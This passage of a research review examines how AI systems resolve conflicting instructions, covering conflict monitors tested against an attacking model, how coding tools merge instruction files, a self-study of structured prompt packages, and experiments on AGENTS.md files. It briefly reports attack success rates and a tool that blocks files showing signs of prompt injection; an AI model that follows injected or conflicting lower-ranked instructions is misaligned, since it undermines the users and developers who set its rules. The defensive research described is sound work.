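1. The model begins its answer, while a second copy of it reads the same conversation and checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked one.
2. If the second copy finds no conflict, the answer continues.
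3. If it finds one, the software discards the answer and adds a warning about which kind of instruction to follow and which to ignore. The model then starts again.

An output monitor works later, by reviewing the finished draft and revising it if it breaks a higher-ranked rule.

For comparison, Kariyappa and Suh tried a fixed warning to follow the higher-priority instruction whenever two conflict. On rules about form, this warning sharply reduced violations. The input monitor's specific warning reduced them further, and the output monitor reduced them most, by 81% to 99% across three models. The difference between the two warnings was clearer when an attacking model kept revising its requests. The fixed warning barely helped GPT-5.3 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable, while the input monitor cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%.

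The next table shows how accurately the input monitor detected conflicts over form.

| Model | Conflicts detected | Unnecessary warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.4% | 2.4% |

The last column excludes alarms that a judge considered reasonable, so the monitors interrupted somewhat more often than the column shows. An unnecessary warning does less harm than an unnecessary deletion, because the original request stays in the conversation. Gemma's success rate on requests without a conflict fell by only about half a point. The main drawback was slower responses, with a median time of 46.8 seconds without a monitor, 54.8 with the input monitor and 69.4 with the output monitor.

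These monitors rank instructions by message role, so they can't rank the customer's requirements against the employee's request when both are in the same user message. A developer could put Calboreanu's ranks in the monitor's prompt, but Kariyappa and Suh didn't test that.

### How coding tools handle several instruction files

Coding tools face this problem whenever a project has more than one file of instructions. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven AI agent tools, nearly all of them for coding, and found several approaches:

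| Tool | What it does with the files |
|---|---|
| Codex | Joins the AGENTS.md files from the project's top folder down to the working folder |
| Gemini CLI | Merges the user's general file with those from extensions and the project |
| Hermes | Looks for several file names in a fixed order and uses the first it finds |
| Mistral Vibe | Loads the main files at the start and those in subfolders when the agent reads something there |

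None of these methods checks whether two instructions contradict each other. According to OpenAI's guide to Codex, later files override earlier ones, but Barbaste and colleagues found that this precedence depends only on position. Both versions of a rule reach the model, which still has to follow the later one. Hermes avoids some conflicts by using only one file, but loses any useful rules in the others. It also blocks an entire file if a scan finds signs of prompt injection.

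Mistral Vibe adds a written ranking with seven levels. Critical instructions come first, followed by the user, the project's AGENTS.md, the user's own AGENTS.md, the tool's defaults, then skills and connected tools, and finally outside data, which the model should treat only as information. The user's request outranks the project's document, which is the reverse of Calboreanu's order. The model still has to apply the ranking itself.

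Choosing a whole file can have effects the user doesn't notice. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. If a team keeps its rules in AGENTS.md and a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md with one personal preference, the tool stops reading the team's rules without warning. Claude Code has a setting to read both files, but the developer first has to realise that something is missing.

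Many projects avoid conflicts by keeping one set of rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found 2,388 projects with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. In 1,722 of them, one file just points to the other, but 598 have separate content in each. The separate files may be compatible, but two developers on one of those projects could be working under different rules because they use different tools.

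### Wrong deletions and when to ask

Removing an instruction makes a mistake harder to correct. If the customer meant 15 pages as a maximum, a 5-page proposal would have been acceptable, and the reviewer has deleted a valid request. The model might have detected the mistake if the original request were still in the package, but it can't from the cleaned version alone. The reviewer should therefore keep the original files and record each change and the reason for it.

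A record also lets users see choices they would otherwise miss. *EnterpriseRAG* prompts the model to give a brief reason for each removal, which is useful if someone reads it. The conflict check also favours instructions related to "Operational Execution", which users wouldn't know if they saw only the final list. The employee should learn that the customer's requirements overrode the 5-page limit before receiving a 15-page proposal.

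The ranking already settles many conflicts, so it's worth interrupting the user only when the answer isn't in the files and would change the result. For example, the ranking can't break a tie between two Authorities or show whether a limit still applies. It also can't show whether Harwell has agreed to be named, and that agreement might justify an exception to the company's rule.

A reviewer could settle the clear conflict, report it, and ask only about the uncertain one:

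> The proposal will be 15 pages long because the customer requires it, so it will exceed your 5-page limit. Company rules forbid naming clients, so it will describe Harwell as a county council. Has Harwell agreed to be named?

If the employee doesn't know, the proposal can leave the name out, since adding a name later is easier than withdrawing one the customer has already read.

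## Whether structured packages improve finished work

Sorting, ranking and checking a package takes time, and the effort is worthwhile only if the finished proposal is better or needs less revision. Calboreanu's records are the only evidence on his full scheme. Controlled experiments on something similar come from software, where developers give coding agents a file of standing instructions and test whether the agents' code works.

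### Calboreanu's field study

The records cover 200 pieces of work that Calboreanu did between November 2025 and February 2026, 102 with Claude and 98 with ChatGPT. The work includes papers, government proposals, code and logos. He compared these with 50 jobs from the same months for which he typed a request without assembling a package. He graded every outcome himself by going back through the conversations.

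| Outcome | Structured package (200 jobs) | No structured package (50 jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted on the first pass | 110 (55%) | 16 (32%) |
| Accepted after revision | 73 (36.5%) | 15 (30%) |
| Usable but incomplete | 11 (5.5%) | 10 (20%) |
| Failed | 6 (3%) | 9 (18%) |
| Average revision cycles | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 23-point gap in first-pass acceptance. If the jobs were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 38 points. A more serious concern is that the two groups of jobs may not have been alike. The group of 50 includes only jobs with enough conversation history for Calboreanu to grade. A request that succeeds at once leaves little history, so this group may contain too many jobs that went badly.

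Calboreanu acknowledges that the comparison group was small, retrospective and not randomised. He adds that all the work came from one person, that he may have behaved differently because he planned to study himself, and that he was more likely to document complex jobs. His method and his skill both improved over the four months. He therefore describes the figures as associations rather than effects of the method.

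Calboreanu links 72% of revision cycles to incomplete context, but he decided what had been missing after he knew how each job had gone. He also counts revision cycles rather than hours. For his own paper, the first draft took about forty-five minutes and the Reviewer stage about three hours, so a job with fewer revisions may still take longer overall.

### Results by type of authority

Calboreanu's strongest result concerns the governing document:

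| Where the authority came from | Jobs | Accepted on the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| A file | 94 | 84 (89%) |
| Statements in the prompt | 78 | 50 (64%) |
| Nowhere; the model had to infer it | 28 | 8 (29%) |

These rows add up to 142 first-pass acceptances, or 71% of the 200 jobs, but the main table has only 110. A third table, which sorts the same number of jobs by package size, also gives about 140, with acceptance rates of 21% for 28 small packages, 72% for 110 medium ones and 89% for 62 large ones. Revision cycles average 2.0 in both this table and the main one, so the tables seem to differ in what they count as a first-pass acceptance. In two of them, Calboreanu may have included drafts that needed only small fixes, but he doesn't say so. He writes in one place that the dataset is not published in full and in another that the extracted data are openly available.

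The missing 32 acceptances could reverse the comparison between a file and a prompt. If all 32 belong to the first row, its rate falls from 89% to 55%, below the 64% for authority stated in the prompt. It would still be higher than the 29% for jobs with no stated authority.

The tool also differs between the rows. Calboreanu estimates that he stated the authority in the prompt in about 80% of his ChatGPT jobs. That is about 78 jobs, which matches the total number of jobs with the authority in the prompt across both tools, so comparing a file with a prompt is nearly the same as comparing Claude with ChatGPT. Package size may differ too, because a governing file adds text. Calboreanu reports that two-file packages with an Authority consistently did better than four-file packages without one, but gives no counts.

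The study mainly compares more context with less. The customer's requirements give the model the names of the eight subsections, so it will write a better proposal with them than without, even if nobody ranks anything. A ranking can change the outcome only where instructions conflict. Calboreanu doesn't report how many packages contained a conflict or how many prompts stated the ranking, and he concedes that the tools don't enforce his roles. To account for the whole 23-point gap, the ranking would have to turn a rejected draft into an accepted one by resolving a conflict in at least 23% of the jobs.

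### The estimate of 12 defects

Calboreanu also estimates how many defects the first draft of his paper contained, using a method called capture-recapture that biologists use to count animals. Two reviewers search the same draft independently. If they find mostly the same defects, few probably remain. The version he uses, the Chapman estimator, is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defects that each reviewer found, and m is the number that both found. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. Together they have found 14, and the formula gives 13 × 11 ÷ 9 − 1, or about 15, so roughly one defect remains.

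ChatGPT found 12 defects when it audited Calboreanu's draft, and Claude found none while writing it. The formula therefore gives an estimate of 1 × 13 ÷ 1 − 1 = 12. When one reviewer finds nothing, their findings can't overlap, and the estimate always equals the other reviewer's count.

Calboreanu admits that the margin of error is extremely wide. He still rates the finding that one audit pass is not enough as "strong", because the first pass caught only 7 of the estimated 12. The audit also caught a claim that the draft had falsely attributed to Andrej Karpathy, which is a better argument for a separate auditor than the formula is.

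Calboreanu calculates that two independent tools would detect 80% of faults, using the 55% first-pass acceptance rate as the chance that one tool detects a fault. But the share of drafts he accepted doesn't measure how many faults a tool would find in them.

### Coding agents with and without an instruction file

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md is easy to remove, which allows a fairer comparison. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had committed such a file. Four coding agents tried each task with no file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' own file. The table shows how often the code passed every test.

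| Agent's model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also made no significant difference on 300 tasks from better-known projects. They raised costs by 20% or more on both sets of tasks, while the developers' files raised costs by up to 19%.

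The agents followed the instructions in the files, but this didn't make them clearly more successful. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which probably explains much of the extra cost.

One reason is that the agents could find much of the same information in the projects' other documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted that documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average for the three models they retested, and did better than the developers' files.

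Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether the way an agent receives the information matters. Claude Code and Codex worked on real changes to three Python projects. They received no file, the whole file in the prompt, or reference pages they could open when needed, with three attempts per task under each condition.

| Agent | No file | Whole file | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
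| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, 15 tasks | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, 17 tasks | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The differences are small, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect even a 30-point effect. In Khatri's own simulation, it would have done so only 57% of the time. The condition in the last column also changes the amount of information, because the reference pages for two of the projects had 10 and 18 times as many words as the original file.

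Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one case, the code had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri reran two such tasks a total of 36 times, and the projects' real files never turned a failure into a pass. A file written for the token task could have included an instruction to renew tokens early, but Khatri leaves open whether such a file would help.

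One file did save time. It included a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and with the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. The average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri found this only in a later, exploratory analysis, and there was no such saving with Codex.

### Contradictions between instruction files

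McMillan's experiment with Claude Code comes closer to the question of ranking, because one of its conditions added a file that contradicted the main one. The main file required a tracking comment at the start of every function, while the added file prohibited such comments inside functions. The full experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions.

Without an instruction file, the agent wrote the tracking comment in none of 1,669 functions. With the main file in its basic form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 67.7% of functions. Adding a second, compatible file gave 68.2%, and adding two more in subfolders gave 61.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the comparison that tested contradictions, compliance was 63.7% without the opposing instruction and 64.1% with it. McMillan's statistical analysis favoured no effect over some effect.

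The agent left out the comment in about 36% of functions whether or not another file opposed it. Ranking the instructions couldn't have prevented the failures that occurred without a conflict. The result doesn't show that contradictions are harmless, because the two instructions weren't equally forceful. The main file said that the agent "MUST" add the comment and gave an audit system as the reason, while the opposing file presented its rule as a matter of readable code. Neither file stated which one took priority.

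Compliance varied much more with the task. It was 71.3% when the agent built an analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganised a sidebar. Within a session, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, compliance that started at 75% would fall to about 63% after ten more functions.

The real decline was less regular. The odds fell steeply for the analytics page, by about 17% per function, but showed no clear overall decline when the agent added a login system. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came early, at the fourth function. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it.

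After accounting for the task, the analysis found no detectable relation between obeying this rule and whether the finished code passed its tests. This is unsurprising, since a tracking comment doesn't affect what the code does. But a customer may reject a proposal that exceeds their page limit, however good the writing is.

### Missing information, excess information and ranking

Calboreanu's large gains are compatible with the small effects of AGENTS.md files because the two results come from different changes to the package. His governing files contained decisions about a particular job, such as the length and sections of the output, that a model couldn't have discovered. An AGENTS.md file describes a whole project, which the agent can read for itself.

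The tasks in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* also came with detailed specifications that a model had written from the original request and the eventual solution, so even an agent with no instruction file had something like an Authority. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of 300 older tasks in the same way, the success rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 30.3% to 46.9% for Qwen3-30B-Coder. These gains are far larger than those from any of the instruction files, though the model that wrote the descriptions had seen the solutions, which it was instructed not to reveal.

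*SkillsBench* (2026) found a similar benefit from carefully chosen skill files, which raised success by 18 to 25 points in three agents. When the agents wrote their own skill files first, success was 8 to 12 points lower than with no files. Files that an agent writes for itself can't supply knowledge it lacks, and they can introduce mistakes and extra text.

Extra instructions can do harm when they ask for more than the task requires. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents passed 98.2% of hidden tests without a rules file and 90.9% with one. Almost all of the drop came from Codex, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys, labels that stop a system from processing the same request twice. The author had not planned this conflict, and the other three agents followed the task. Calboreanu's ranking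 wouldn't have settled it, since both rules were in the same file and so had the same rank.

Shortening the list of rules may not help by itself. In *TellOnce* (2026), coding agents satisfied 31.6% of users' preferences with no written rules, 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt and 54.0% with only the relevant ones. The figure rose to 70.1% when software also checked the agents' actions against the relevant rules as they worked.

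A governing file can also be wrong. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules in such files about which parts of a program may depend on which. The code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written. Some of these rules describe the design a team wants, so an agent should perhaps follow them in new code. Ranking the file first doesn't tell the agent whether a rule is a goal or a mistaken description.

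Large surveys of real projects can't separate these possibilities. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that when teams adopted coding agents, code quality declined almost only in projects that had committed no instruction files. This result resembles Calboreanu's and has a similar weakness. Teams that write down their standards may also review code more carefully, and the paper warns that such discipline may explain part of the difference.

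### An experiment that would isolate the ranking

Calboreanu proposes a controlled trial of his whole method against ordinary use of AI. Such a trial would be valuable, but it would change the documents, the roles, the stages and the ranking all at once. To isolate the ranking, every version of a package must contain the same files in the same order, with only the statement of priority changed. For the proposal, there would be three main versions:

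| Version | Sentence at the top of the package |
|---|---|
| No ranking | "These files and this request concern the same proposal." |
| Document first | "If they conflict, the requirements override this request." |
| Prompt first | "If they conflict, this request overrides the requirements." |

The neutral sentence controls for the effect of adding any text. This control is useful because *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes earlier research in which randomly chosen rules helped coding agents about as much as rules people had selected. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* did the same for whole files with a neutral file of the same length as its rules file.

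The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Collect about 200 jobs from several organisations, and plant one conflict between the governing document and the prompt in each.
2. Have someone who knows the job record which instruction the recipient would want followed. In some jobs this should be the document. In others it should be the prompt, for example because the customer has changed the page limit by phone.
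3. Make a second copy of each job with the two values exchanged, so that the document asks for 5 pages and the prompt for 15. This prevents a model's preference for short or long answers from looking like obedience.
4. Run every version several times in new conversations.
5. Use a program to check which instruction the output follows. Ask graders who don't know which version produced it whether the recipient would accept the work.

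*Harness-IF* (2026) provides a precedent for the third step. When a rule could suitably go in several places, such as different instruction files, the benchmark assigns it to one at random without changing its meaning. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in compliance to the rule's placement rather than its content.

The main measure would be

control by the ranking = D(document first) − D(prompt first)

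where D is the share of outputs that follow the document. The prompt-first version is essential, as these invented results show:

| Possible result | No ranking | Document first | Prompt first | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking governs | 60% | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| The ranking has no effect | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| The model mostly follows its own preference | 85% | 97% | 80% | 17 points |

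An experiment with only the document-first version would show high obedience in all three cases. Pandey's comparison of a skill file with stored memory included runs with no ranking but never reversed the ranking. It also measured which source the model followed rather than whether the finished work was acceptable.

Control and usefulness are separate results. A model that obeys the document-first ranking perfectly will produce the wrong proposal whenever the prompt contains a genuine correction. If the document is right in a share q of conflicts, the ranking changes acceptance in jobs with a conflict by

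q × gain − (1 − q) × loss

Here the gain is the rise in acceptance when the document is right, and the loss is the fall when the prompt is right. Suppose the document is right 80% of the time, the gain is 20 points and the loss is 30 points. Acceptance on jobs with a conflict then rises by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 points. If only one job in ten contains a conflict, acceptance over all jobs rises by one point.

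Khatri's simulation suggests that detecting a ten-point difference with 80% probability takes about 120 to 200 tasks. With 200 tasks, two copies of each, three versions and three attempts, the experiment needs 3,600 runs per model. Going from three attempts to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which contradicts Khatri's conclusion that extra attempts barely help. The difficulty of the tasks also needs to suit each model, because 6 of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents tried gave mixed results for one agent and all passes or all failures for the other.

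Two additions would answer practical questions with little extra work. Testing packages without conflicts would show whether a ranking worsens the output when there is nothing to resolve. Testing a version with the lower-ranked instruction deleted would show whether someone who has already found the conflict gains anything by ranking the instructions instead of deleting one.

The experiment can't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary work, because its conflicts were planted. To find out, someone would have to read a few hundred real packages and count the instructions that can't be followed together. Calboreanu's 200 jobs would be a good place to start, since his records already list each package's files and their roles.
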